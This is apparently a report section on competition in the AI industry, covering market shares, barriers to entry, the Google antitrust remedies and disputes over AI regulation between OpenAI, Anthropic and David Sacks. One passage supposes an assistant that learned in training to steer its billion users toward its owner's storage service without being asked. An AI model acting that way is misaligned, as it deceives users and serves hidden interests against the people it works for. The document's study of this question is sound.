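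In October Meta reversed course and published Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, calls it the strongest American open model by some margin, though it was competing with Chinese models released months earlier. In the same week Meta introduced a more capable model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights. Outsiders therefore received Meta's second-best model about half a year late. It is still very useful to a hospital or a small software firm, but it does little to help a company compete with Meta at the frontier.

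Alibaba also seems to be becoming less open. It released a small, 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source licence, but restricted commercial use of the full 2.4-trillion-parameter version. In mid-November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, as Bloomberg reported in *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

Developers often publish weights some time after launching a model, so one closed launch does not prove a change of policy. RedMonk finds that Chinese companies usually take 10 to 14 days, and American ones often 100 or more, if they publish at all. Moonshot took 11 days with K3 and about as long with K3.1 Pro. A useful record includes the launch date, the date the weights were published, and whether the company had a better closed model by then. A growing delay would suggest that a developer needs outsiders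 less than it did. The people behind those 151,000 Qwen projects can keep every version they have downloaded, but for Qwen4-Max they depend on Alibaba's terms.

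## Measuring how concentrated the AI market is and whether rivals can enter

Depending on one company's terms is a smaller problem for customers who can easily go elsewhere. To judge whether they can, an outsider needs to know how many suppliers there are, how large each is, and what it would cost to switch or to start a new supplier. "The AI market" is too broad to measure as a whole, because making chips, renting out computers, training models and getting products to the public are separate businesses. OpenAI is one of the largest model developers but owns very little of the hardware it uses, while Google is large in all four.

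It makes sense to measure firms' market shares separately in each layer of the market (chips, cloud computing, models and distribution). The next step is to measure how hard it is for new firms to enter each layer and for customers to switch suppliers, because a layer with one dominant firm may be less worrying if rivals can enter easily than a layer with five firms that no one else can join.

### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

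Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares. As Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines* explains, a market with a single firm scores 10,000. Three firms with shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent score 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms most of the weight, so rough figures for small firms barely affect the score.

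Under 2023 guidelines, US regulators presume that a merger between competitors is illegal if it leaves the Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). In a market split 50, 30 and 20 per cent, a merger of the two smaller firms would raise the index from 3,800 to 5,000. The presumption applies only to mergers, so a score of 3,800 is not itself illegal. The threshold is also a policy choice. Under the 2010 guidelines it was 2,500, with an increase of more than 200, so a market at 2,200 went from below the threshold to above it in 2023 without any company changing size.

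### Shares in each layer

| Layer | Shares used | Index | The same layer, defined differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Chips named in AI research, 2026: Nvidia 91% | At least 8,280 | At most about 6,800 by computing power installed worldwide |
| Cloud | All cloud infrastructure, third quarter of 2026: Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Alibaba and Oracle 4% each, others smaller | About 1,360 | About 3,475 if customers consider only the largest three |
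| Models | Computing power used by five leading developers, end of 2025: OpenAI 28%, Google DeepMind 26%, Anthropic 19%, Meta 16%, SpaceXAI 10% | About 2,220 | Below 1,800 if smaller developers hold just over 10% |
| Distribution | US general web searches, 2020: Google about 90% | At least 8,100 | Lower if chatbots count as rivals to search |

*Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports the cloud shares, which come from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. With an index of 1,360, cloud computing looks fairly competitive. But a bank that needs data centres in dozens of countries may consider only Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and if the market is limited to those three, the index is two and a half times as high. Economists choose between such definitions by imagining that one company owned everything in the proposed market and raised prices by about 5 per cent. If so many customers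 would leave that the increase lost money, the definition is too narrow. The bank would probably pay the higher price, whereas a startup might move to a smaller host, so the two customers could be in different markets.

AI services also make up only about a third of cloud spending, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The rest includes spending on ordinary databases and websites, so a company could rank third in the cloud market overall and still lead in AI.

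For chips, the 91 per cent comes from Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), which an investment firm publishes. It counts the chips that researchers name in open publications, so it may undercount those that Google designs for itself and seldom needs to sell. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google's in-house chips have the computing power of almost 4 million Nvidia H100s, a standard unit for comparing AI chips. That is about a fifth of the world total, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei make chips too, so Nvidia's share of installed computing power must be below about 80 per cent. The case for counting Google's chips as part of the market is stronger now that Google sells some to other data centre operators. Their inclusion was debatable when outsiders could only rent them.

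Ownership of the chips is less concentrated but becoming more so. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter, and all Chinese companies together had about 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and any computing they rent abroad.

The model shares are the least reliable of the four. They come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power each developer uses, and a developer can use a lot while selling little. The estimates are also very uncertain, with Google DeepMind's between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Revenue shares would be better, but Google and Meta do not report their model revenue separately.

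The index also treats every firm as independent, although Google has invested in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing. Counting the two as one company would raise the score for models from 2,220 to about 3,220. That would overstate concentration, because they compete for the same customers and Google does not run Anthropic. But Google does gain when Anthropic does well, and the index does not reflect this.

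The 90 per cent figure for distribution is the trial court's finding in the government's search case against Google. It predates ChatGPT, which now has around a billion users, according to Epoch AI. IT Masters Mag's *Proveedores de nube Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Google's own Gemini app has also reached a billion users. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe may be doing so instead of searching Google, even though a chatbot is not a search engine.

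### What a newcomer would have to overcome

A developer pays for research and training once, however many people use the result. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and that roughly half of its computing in 2025 went to research and training. If the split is similar in 2026, research and training will cost about $25 for each of OpenAI's billion users. A rival with 50 million users would need $500 from each to match that spending. The larger company's advantage is strongest for the newest capabilities, because a company willing to match them some months later can spend far less.

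Money is not always enough to enter the market, because AI chips are scarce. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing roughly 6,200 AI chips a day and that customers were using them almost as quickly. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its computing through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so it has already reserved capacity that a newcomer might have to wait for. If the shortage ended, these contracts could become a burden, because OpenAI would be paying more than newcomers for its computing.

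Nvidia has a further advantage in CUDA, the software that programmers have used since 2007 to run general computing tasks on its chips. Years of code, tools and training are built around CUDA, so a customer who buys a rival's chips may have to rewrite and retest software. Suppose a firm spends $10 million a year on Nvidia chips, a rival's chips cost 20 per cent less, and switching would cost $5 million. The firm would save $2 million a year and take two and a half years to recover the cost, and newer chips may be on sale by then. A firm that spends $1 billion a year would save $200 million a year, so it would recover even a $50 million switching cost in three months.

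This helps explain why the largest customers have done the most to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* calls Google's chip programme the most mature among the big cloud companies. Amazon and Meta also have programmes. Smaller firms benefit when they rent those chips, but they then depend on a cloud company instead of Nvidia.

Default placement works because people tend to keep the default. Most never change the search engine on their phone, though they can, and Google paid more than $26 billion in 2021 to be the default on other companies' devices and browsers. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argued in 2025 that Google was doing the same with AI by building Gemini into its search page. ChatGPT weakens this argument, because it reached about as many people as the Gemini app without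 owning a phone system or a popular browser. Defaults probably matter more for a product that is only as good as its rivals than for one that is plainly better.

Large companies also learn more from their users, mainly about rare questions. If people ask a question once in every 10 million searches, a search engine with a billion searches a day receives it 100 times daily, and the company can learn which result they choose. An engine with 10 million searches a day receives it only once. Both have plenty of data on common questions. Chatbot developers can learn in a similar way from answers that users reject or ask the model to redo.

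The last advantage is newer and more speculative. In *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a small lead could become enormous once AI greatly speeds up AI research. Suppose one company is three months ahead. At today's pace, that lead amounts to three months of progress. If the company's AI makes research eight times as fast, the same lead amounts to two years of progress at today's pace. The rival might speed up just as much when it reached the same point, but until then it would be far behind.

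Cotra also points out that the leader could keep its best system for internal use. Market shares would then not measure its advantage, because the company would not be selling that system. Cotra suggests requiring developers to sell any model they use internally. Another remedy would be to deliberately keep several companies level, but a closer race leaves each with less time for safety work. The argument depends on how much AI accelerates research, and on whether scarce chips slow the leader even when good ideas are plentiful.

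### Investments that return as sales

Cloud companies and chipmakers have invested heavily in AI developers that are also their customers, so some of the money comes back to them as revenue. For example, a cloud company might pay $10 billion for a stake in a developer that agrees to spend $8 billion on the investor's cloud over four years. Providing that service might cost the investor 60 per cent of the price, or $4.8 billion.

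| Over four years | Cloud company | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Pays $10 billion | Receives $10 billion |
| Cloud purchases | Receives $8 billion | Pays $8 billion |
| Electricity, chips and staff for the service | Pays $4.8 billion | – |
| Cash left from the deal | $6.8 billion less than before | $2 billion more than before |

The cloud company reports an extra $2 billion of revenue a year, although no outside customer has paid anything yet. The company is $6.8 billion out of pocket, and its return depends on the value of the stake. To judge how solid the revenue is, an investor could check how much of the developer's cloud bill its own customers cover. Customer payments of $6 billion over the four years could fund three-quarters of the bill, but if customers pay only $500 million, the arrangement lasts only as long as someone keeps investing.

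New AI companies make such deals because they need computing more than anything else, and a cloud company can supply it more cheaply than a bank could lend the money. The competition problem comes from the conditions attached. For example, a developer that has promised to spend $8 billion with one supplier cannot gain much by moving to a cheaper one after a year, because it still owes the first supplier the remaining $6 billion.

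The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its power to demand company documents to study the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, and Google and Anthropic. Its staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies had obtained shares of revenue or profit, some rights of consultation and control, and commitments from the AI developers to spend much of the investment on the cloud companies' services. The staff warned that the deals could make it harder for other developers to get computing power and skilled workers, raise the cost of switching clouds, and give the investors sensitive technical and business information that competitors lacked. They did not find that any partnership had broken the law.

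According to the AI Now Institute, Microsoft was entitled in 2025 to 20 per cent of OpenAI's revenue and had access to its intellectual property. Their early deal was exclusive, but the terms have since loosened in some respects. OpenAI now also gets computing from Oracle and CoreWeave, a specialist AI cloud company, and it renegotiated with Microsoft in April 2026. Anthropic rents computing from Google, Amazon and SpaceX. A developer with several suppliers can bargain with each, so the FTC's concern about switching is less serious for the largest developers than it was in January 2025. The concern FTC staff described still applies to startups with one cloud partner.

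Nvidia helped create a competitor to its own customers by investing in CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out in competition with the big clouds. According to the AI Now Institute, CoreWeave's 2025 share listing documents revealed heavy debt and a great dependence on customers such as Microsoft. By the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave had 2 per cent of the world cloud market. That is real entry, although a few customers and one supplier could still seriously damage the company.

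### What courts have done about Google

The most developed attempt to undo this kind of advantage is the US search case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising. The Justice Department then asked him to make Google sell its Chrome browser. In September 2025 Mehta rejected that request, along with requests for screens that let users choose a search engine and for a complete ban on payments for placement. Competition from AI strongly influenced his decision. He wrote that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *How AI Upended a Historic Antitrust Case Against Google*.

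The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) restricts Google's contracts and requires it to help competitors. Google may pay to be the default, but each agreement must end within a year. It may not require phone manufacturers to take Search, Chrome or Gemini in order to get the Play app store. This kind of bundling had made Android less open than its licence suggested. If these terms did not also cover AI products, Google might use its existing position to win that new market.

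Qualified competitors can also obtain parts of Google's web index and some of the user data behind its ranking systems, for what it costs Google to supply them. They may buy search results from Google for five years, but only for up to 40 per cent of their US queries in the first year and a smaller share after that. The declining limit is meant to push them to build their own search engines, though a small company may struggle to answer the other 60 per cent of its queries well in the first year.

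These provisions are not yet working. *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (Koenig, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 30 October 2026, nearly a year after the judgment, Mehta expressed concern that preparations were dragging on. In November the committee of experts that oversees the data sharing told him that AI companies could receive Google's results without using them for "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on search results. *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results* (Koenig, 2026) reports this as support for including AI companies. But a chatbot developer might want the results mainly for grounding, so the restriction could remove much of their value.

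Both sides have appealed, and the appeals court will hear them in January 2027, according to *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (Perlman, 2026). The states that sued want to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine. Without a ban, they argue, Google is "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google replies that it won by competing on the merits, as MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) reports. They disagree about whether Google's lead reflects merit or sustains itself, a question that arises with any market lead. A ban would also hurt Apple and browser makers, which get part of their income from Google's payments and could themselves be competitors.

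In a separate case over advertising technology, Judge Leonie Brinkema also declined to break Google up. Google runs both the software that websites use to sell advertising space and the exchange where buyers bid for it. In April 2025, she found that Google had illegally tied the two. Her remedies opinion of September 2026 requires Google to end the tie and give rival software access to the exchange's bids. According to National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, the government's expert thought that dropping one pricing rule would cut Google's fee from 20 to about 16.6 per cent. A website would then keep about $34 more from every $1,000 of advertising.

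Brinkema required a "significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the monopoly before she would order a sale. That test would be hard to meet in a case to break up an AI company, because a market leader usually has some lawful advantages too. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies* (Montoya, 2026) argues that the two rulings together change very little for Google's monopolies. The Justice Department called the advertising decision a "significant victory", and Google plans to appeal the finding against it. It is too early to tell who is right about the effects, because the changes have barely begun.

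The FTC's case against Meta depended on how the market was defined. The FTC wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and argued that Meta dominated apps for keeping up with friends and family. Judge James Boasberg ruled against the FTC in November 2025. He counted TikTok and YouTube as competitors, and found that Meta did not have a monopoly in that wider market. The FTC had sued in 2020, when TikTok was a much weaker rival. A slow case can therefore fail because the market has changed. New rivals may have restored the competition the FTC wanted, but the purchases may also have prevented something better from developing.

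Intent may become harder to prove when AI makes the commercial decisions. Suppose an assistant with a billion users recommends its owner's storage service more often than better ones. The owner may have ordered this, or the model may have learned to do it in training without anyone asking for it. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, suggests that authorities consider whether a firm could reasonably have predicted or prevented such an outcome, instead of relying on evidence of intent. To judge this, authorities would need the firm's test records.

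### Evidence of close rivalry

The leading AI models are close in capability, which complicates the case that the market is concentrated. Cotra, who is worried about concentrated power, describes ChatGPT and Claude as "fairly interchangeable" and says Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the past couple of years. The best open-weight models are only some months behind. Customers would have an obvious reason to leave a company that raised its prices sharply or let its product stagnate.

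Prices have also fallen very fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. On one test of PhD-level science, the cost of scoring 75 per cent fell 750-fold in less than 18 months, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents. Monopolists rarely cut prices this fast, even when their costs are falling.

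Newcomers have also entered the cloud market. SpaceX, which absorbed Musk's xAI, and Anthropic joined the top ten cloud providers for the first time in the third quarter of 2026, with 3 and 2 per cent of the market respectively. Musk founded xAI only in 2023. Its rise shows that someone with access to tens of billions of dollars can enter, but that is a low standard for an open market. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newer cloud companies to struggle to make a profit and some to merge.

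Amazon's share of the cloud market fell from 29 to 26 per cent in a year, while Google's rose from 13 to 16. If both kept changing at that rate, Google would overtake Amazon in less than two years. Yet Amazon, Microsoft and Google together still have 61 per cent of the market, the same as in 2023. Their combined share rose to 63 per cent in between, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). Amazon faces strong competition, but mostly from Microsoft and Google, which were already enormous.

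### How prices can fall while control lasts

Epoch AI's 13-fold figure measures the price of a fixed level of ability, but much of the demand is for the newest models. A law firm may use last year's model to sort emails but pay full price for the best one to check a contract. The seller of the newest model can therefore earn well for a few months, lower the price when rivals catch up, and move its customers to the next model.

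Total spending can rise even as prices fall. If the price of a task falls 13-fold and people use AI for 20 times as many tasks, they spend 54 per cent more. Something like this seems to be happening to cloud companies. The cloud market grew 55 per cent in a year to $168 billion a quarter, and Google Cloud's operating profit rose from 23.7 to 36.2 per cent of its revenue. The AI Now Institute argues that cloud companies gain whether or not models become cheaper, since cheap models attract more use and expensive ones need more computing. However, high profits during a shortage don't prove lasting power, because if competition works, they should attract new data centres and then shrink.

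Cheaper AI can make customers less likely to switch. Suppose a company pays $20,000 a month for a model, and a rival charges 25 per cent less. Switching would cost $60,000 in rewriting instructions and retesting software, which the company would recover in a year by saving $5,000 a month. If both prices then fall 13-fold, the same use costs about $1,540 a month and the saving is only $385. Recovering the $60,000 would now take 13 years, so the company sensibly stays with its current model. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) gives a real example of switching costs, in which hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI changed how outside software connected to its GPT-3.5 model.

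AI may reduce this obstacle as well, because a coding agent can do much of the rewriting. If the agent cut the $60,000 to $3,000, the company would recover the cost in eight months even at the lower prices. Testing whether a new model is safe for patients or borrowers is harder to automate, so hospitals and banks would probably still find it harder to switch models than software firms would.

Low prices also don't reduce a developer's control over releases and safeguards. Switching helps a customer who dislikes those decisions only if a rival has made different ones. Three developers may compete hard on price while all withholding the same kind of information from the public.

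If customers are leaving a market leader for a better product, its share of new contracts will fall before its total market share does, because existing customers are slow to switch. A company with 60 per cent of all customers but only 30 per cent of this year's new ones is losing its lead. In cloud computing, the useful evidence is whether developers switch providers when their spending commitments expire. In chips, it is whether medium-sized firms leave Nvidia, since Google and Amazon could always afford to.

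Sudden interruptions also help to show whether customers use a product for its quality or out of habit. While Anthropic's best models were offline in the summer of 2026, businesses had to try something else. If most of them stayed with the replacement, switching is easier than it looks. If they returned at once, they either preferred Claude or had built too much around it to leave easily. The amount they spent on the temporary move would help to show which.

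## Weighing the free-market case against regulation, and tracing corporate money in AI politics

The free-market case against AI regulation starts from the idea that lawmakers may have little to add if customers can easily leave a bad supplier. It presents policy as a choice between innovation and interference, with competition as the main safeguard. Some of the arguments for this view are good. Companies also spend a lot of money promoting it, and executives of at least one frontier developer have paid to promote the opposite view. Knowing who paid for an argument is useful, but it doesn't show whether the argument is right.

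### From electronic commerce to the race with China

In July 1997 the Clinton administration published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, which shaped US internet policy for years. Its first principle was that the private sector should lead. It said governments should avoid undue restrictions on online trade, and any laws they passed should be predictable, minimal, consistent and simple. The administration preferred to let companies regulate themselves on privacy, but warned that it would reconsider if they failed.

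The administration wanted less law in some areas, but it also wanted strong copyright protection online and common rules for electronic contracts, because sellers needed both. Today's arguments against regulation are often similarly selective. A developer that opposes a safety law may still rely on trade-secret law and ask the government to stop foreign rivals from copying its models.

American internet companies did not regulate themselves as the administration had hoped, though light rules may well have helped them grow. In May 2000 the FTC reported on a random sample of busy commercial websites that collected personal information. Only 20 per cent followed all four of its basic privacy standards, even in part. A majority of the commissioners asked Congress for a privacy law, but Congress never passed a general one.

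Companies now also warn of a "patchwork" of differing state laws and argue that domestic rules will help China. President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up as a reason for milder rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

The patchwork argument confuses how uniform the rules are with how strict they are. Suppose a startup spends $200,000 to comply with one state's law and $50,000 for each further law that differs from it. Fifty different laws would cost it $2.65 million, a serious burden. But the extra cost would be small if the other 49 states copied the first. A single strict federal law would also be just as uniform as a single weak one, so a company that objects only to inconsistency should be willing to accept the strict one.

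### OpenAI's letter to California's governor

OpenAI used both arguments in August 2025, while California's legislature was considering the bill that became SB 53. Its head of global affairs set them out in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), and the company published a shorter version the next day (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI wanted California to treat a frontier developer as complying with state law if it had signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's code of practice, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency. It also wanted the state to exempt smaller developers.

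The two texts combine factual claims, predictions and value judgements, which need different kinds of checking.

| OpenAI's statement | Kind | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It has committed to the EU code and to federal testing | Fact | Look up the code's signatories and ask for the terms of the federal agreement |
| "OpenAI is a non-profit" | Fact, half true | The nonprofit controlled a for-profit business, which sold the products |
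| About 1,000 AI bills are moving through state legislatures | Fact, but about bills | Count the laws that passed |
| Federal bodies can run safety tests that a state cannot | Fact, plausible | Compare staff, skills and access to secret information |
| A patchwork could slow innovation without improving safety | Prediction | Compare investment, releases and incidents before and after the laws |
| California could fall behind, much as its 1970 environmental law held back housing | Prediction from an analogy | See whether developers leave or stop hiring |
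| Chinese companies will benefit from inconsistent state rules | Prediction | See whether they gain customers because of the rules |
| "US-led democratic AI" must prevail | Value judgement | No data can settle it |

The figure of 1,000 bills is less alarming than it sounds, because most bills never become law. According to the National Conference of State Legislatures, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures in 2025, and many dealt with narrow subjects such as faked images. OpenAI did write "some subset" of the 1,000, but it did not estimate the subset's size or what compliance would cost.

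Lehane also asked Newsom to imagine the Space Race if regulations had held back California's aerospace industry. But the Space Race was a government programme. Federal agencies set exacting specifications, inspected contractors' work and bought most of the first integrated circuits, so the example supports public investment more than it supports leaving an industry alone.

Together, the two requests would have left California's law directly binding hardly anyone. The state would have exempted small developers, and large ones could have satisfied it by signing something else. One option was an agreement with a federal agency, which a company enters voluntarily and may be able to leave. A reader could accept every factual claim in the letter and still oppose this result.

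OpenAI was right that making a company repeat the same test for two governments wastes money. California accepted a narrow version of this argument in SB 53, which lets a state office recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are about as strict as the state's or stricter.

### The strongest case for light rules

The best argument for restraint rests on the limits of what officials can know, and it doesn't require trust in AI companies. Dickinson draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that the knowledge needed for good economic decisions is scattered among many people and no central authority can collect it. An official who writes detailed rules for AI has to guess which techniques will matter in three years. A wrong guess may be hard to correct, because changing a US regulation is so slow and legally risky that agencies often avoid it. They rely instead on informal guidance,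 which gets less public scrutiny. Dickinson adds that people have demanded laws against novels, comic books, radio and video games in panics that later looked excessive.

Compliance also has fixed costs. Suppose a law requires audits, records and specialist staff that cost $5 million a year whatever the company's size. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million would spend half. That expense would stop some newcomers from starting. Dominant companies can also send experts and lawyers to every hearing, so the final text is likely to suit them. A well-meant law could therefore reduce competition without making the public safer.

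These arguments support some kinds of restraint better than others. Regulators know less than developers partly because developers withhold information, which is a reason to require disclosure. Hayek's point is strong against officials who want to choose a technical method, but much weaker against a duty to report a break-in. Companies with enough influence to shape a statute in their favor can also use that influence to keep one from passing. Dickinson prefers the general law of negligence and fraud, but it mostly applies after someone has been harmed. The injured person then has to prove what happened inside the company, and cannot recover more than the company and its insurers can pay.

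### What happened after Europe's data protection law

The claim about small companies is easier to test because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on a known date, 25 May 2018. It restricted the use of personal data and allowed fines of up to 4 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue.

*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for advertising, counting visitors and similar tasks before and after the GDPR took effect. Within a week, use of these vendors for visitors in the EU had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep large vendors than small ones, so concentration in the vendor market, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, rose by 17 per cent. Most of the increase came from vendors that handled personal data, and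 the relative shares of Google and Facebook grew.

A leading vendor can gain share in this way while losing business. Suppose one vendor has 40 of 100 contracts and six others have 10 each, which gives an index of 2,200. Websites then cancel 15 contracts, one with the leader and 14 spread evenly among the rest. The leader now has 39 contracts, but its share rises from 40 to 46 per cent and the index rises by 18 per cent to about 2,590.

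The GDPR study partly supports both sides. Fewer companies received people's data, as lawmakers intended, so the greater concentration came with a real benefit. Across the whole market, both the fall in vendor use and the rise in concentration had disappeared by the end of 2018. They lasted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely. The study compared the market before and after the law took effect, so other events could have contributed, but the law is the obvious cause because the change happened suddenly, in one week.

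*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Rebecca Janssen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, 2022) is more worrying for newcomers. It followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019 and found that GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and that launches of new ones fell by half. Most apps never attract many users, so the immediate loss to the public may have been small, but nobody knows which of the missing apps would have succeeded.

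In the vendor market, the websites' choices mattered as well as the vendors' costs. A website manager may have thought a famous vendor was legally safer. After a new AI law, a hospital choosing between a frontier developer and a startup might reason the same way. Exempting the startup would reduce its paperwork but would not make a cautious hospital trust it.

### Thresholds for small AI companies

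Lawmakers have tried to address the fixed costs of compliance by exempting small companies. SB 53 applies its heaviest duties only to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's frontier AI law, as amended, uses the same revenue figure. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is at most 1 per cent of a covered company's revenue, so the claim that such laws crush startups is weak.

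A revenue threshold puts a sudden burden on companies that just cross it. A company that grows from $495 million to $505 million in revenue would spend half of the extra $10 million on compliance that year. Revenue is also a poor guide to danger. A company with $5 billion from investors and no products on sale could train one of the world's most capable models and still avoid the heaviest duties.

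Computing power is a more direct measure of capability, but a threshold based on it quickly becomes outdated. In October 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

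Arithmetic supports part of his complaint. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10²⁵ operations take roughly 7 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the final training run would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. A revenue threshold like California's would protect most startups but would miss a rich company with no sales.

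### Amodei's proposals and the charge of regulatory capture

Leading companies sometimes ask for regulation, and it can be hard to tell why. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government should license the developers of the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring official approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead. His views or OpenAI's interests may have changed. The terms of a proposal a company supports are better evidence of its motives than its support for "regulation" in general.

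Dario Amodei had called for compulsory testing in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law with five elements:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of a model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
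2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the most advanced models.
3. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
4. Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
5. The government could block training or use when a model's capabilities passed set limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

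Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture". As VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, he argued that a big laboratory with a single family of models can absorb the fixed costs, but companies that build many small, specialised models cannot. OpenAI had made nearly the same point to Newsom, writing that large firms can absorb compliance costs and early-stage teams often cannot.

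Sacks's charge is specific enough to test because he names winners and losers and offers an alternative. He would rely on product liability and on customers, arguing that they already punish models that behave unpredictably. His charge is weakest on whether the rules would cover small developers at all. Amodei had earlier accepted an exemption for less capable models from startups and universities, and his five elements are aimed at frontier AI. Sacks's charge fits the draft with the 10²⁵ threshold much better than it fits the November outline.

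That draft also upset people who want stricter rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some were "viscerally angry" because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic promised to revise it. A bill can have both faults if it covers too many companies and gives officials too little power over any of them.

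A developer that wanted protection above all would probably ask for immunity from lawsuits and a federal limit on how strict state laws can be. Amodei instead wrote that obeying the new law should not shield a company from liability, and that states should be free to go further in most areas, in passages thezvi quotes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Sacks had accused the laboratories in September of wanting an approval process that would override product liability, and Amodei answered him directly in the November text. Other parts of the plan do suit Anthropic, since Amodei repeats his earlier calls for chip controls and action against distillation, as InfoCom reports.

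The waiting period could help or harm Anthropic, depending on how Congress wrote it. Suppose the leading company is 100 days ahead and has to wait 75 days before using its new model for research. If its rival also has to wait 75 days after reaching the same capability, the leader stays 100 days ahead. If the rule covers only models that set a new record, the rival can start at once and the lead shrinks to 25 days. The effect on competition depends more on which models the rule covers than on whether the wait is 60 or 90 days.

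A ninety-day wait would also give Chinese developers time to catch up. The best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by four months, and the wait would take up most of that gap. This is one reason Amodei pairs the slowdown with export controls. If the controls fail, his plan becomes much harder to defend by its own standards.

Sacks had another answer in September, when Amodei first proposed slowing down. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes him telling Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead", because the two have a "duopoly on frontier intelligence" and need nobody's permission. Anthropic has since partly done so, postponing the start of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. But calling the two companies a duopoly is awkward for Sacks, who relies on competition to discipline companies. Townhall's commentary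 later in the article calls AI one of the most competitive sectors in America. If that is right, a company that slows down alone will lose customers to those that don't. If Sacks is right, customers who dislike both leaders have nowhere comparable to go. The two companies could agree to slow down together, but an agreement between competitors to restrict what they produce may break antitrust law, which gives them a reason to involve the government.

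Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Greg Casar, the Democrat whose questions OpenAI answered thinly after the Hugging Face incident, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). thezvi supports risk reports but doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company could not game. If large companies can satisfy a rule on paper while small ones struggle to afford compliance, then Sacks and the safety advocates are both right about that rule. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Amodei's company is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be the one to police it.

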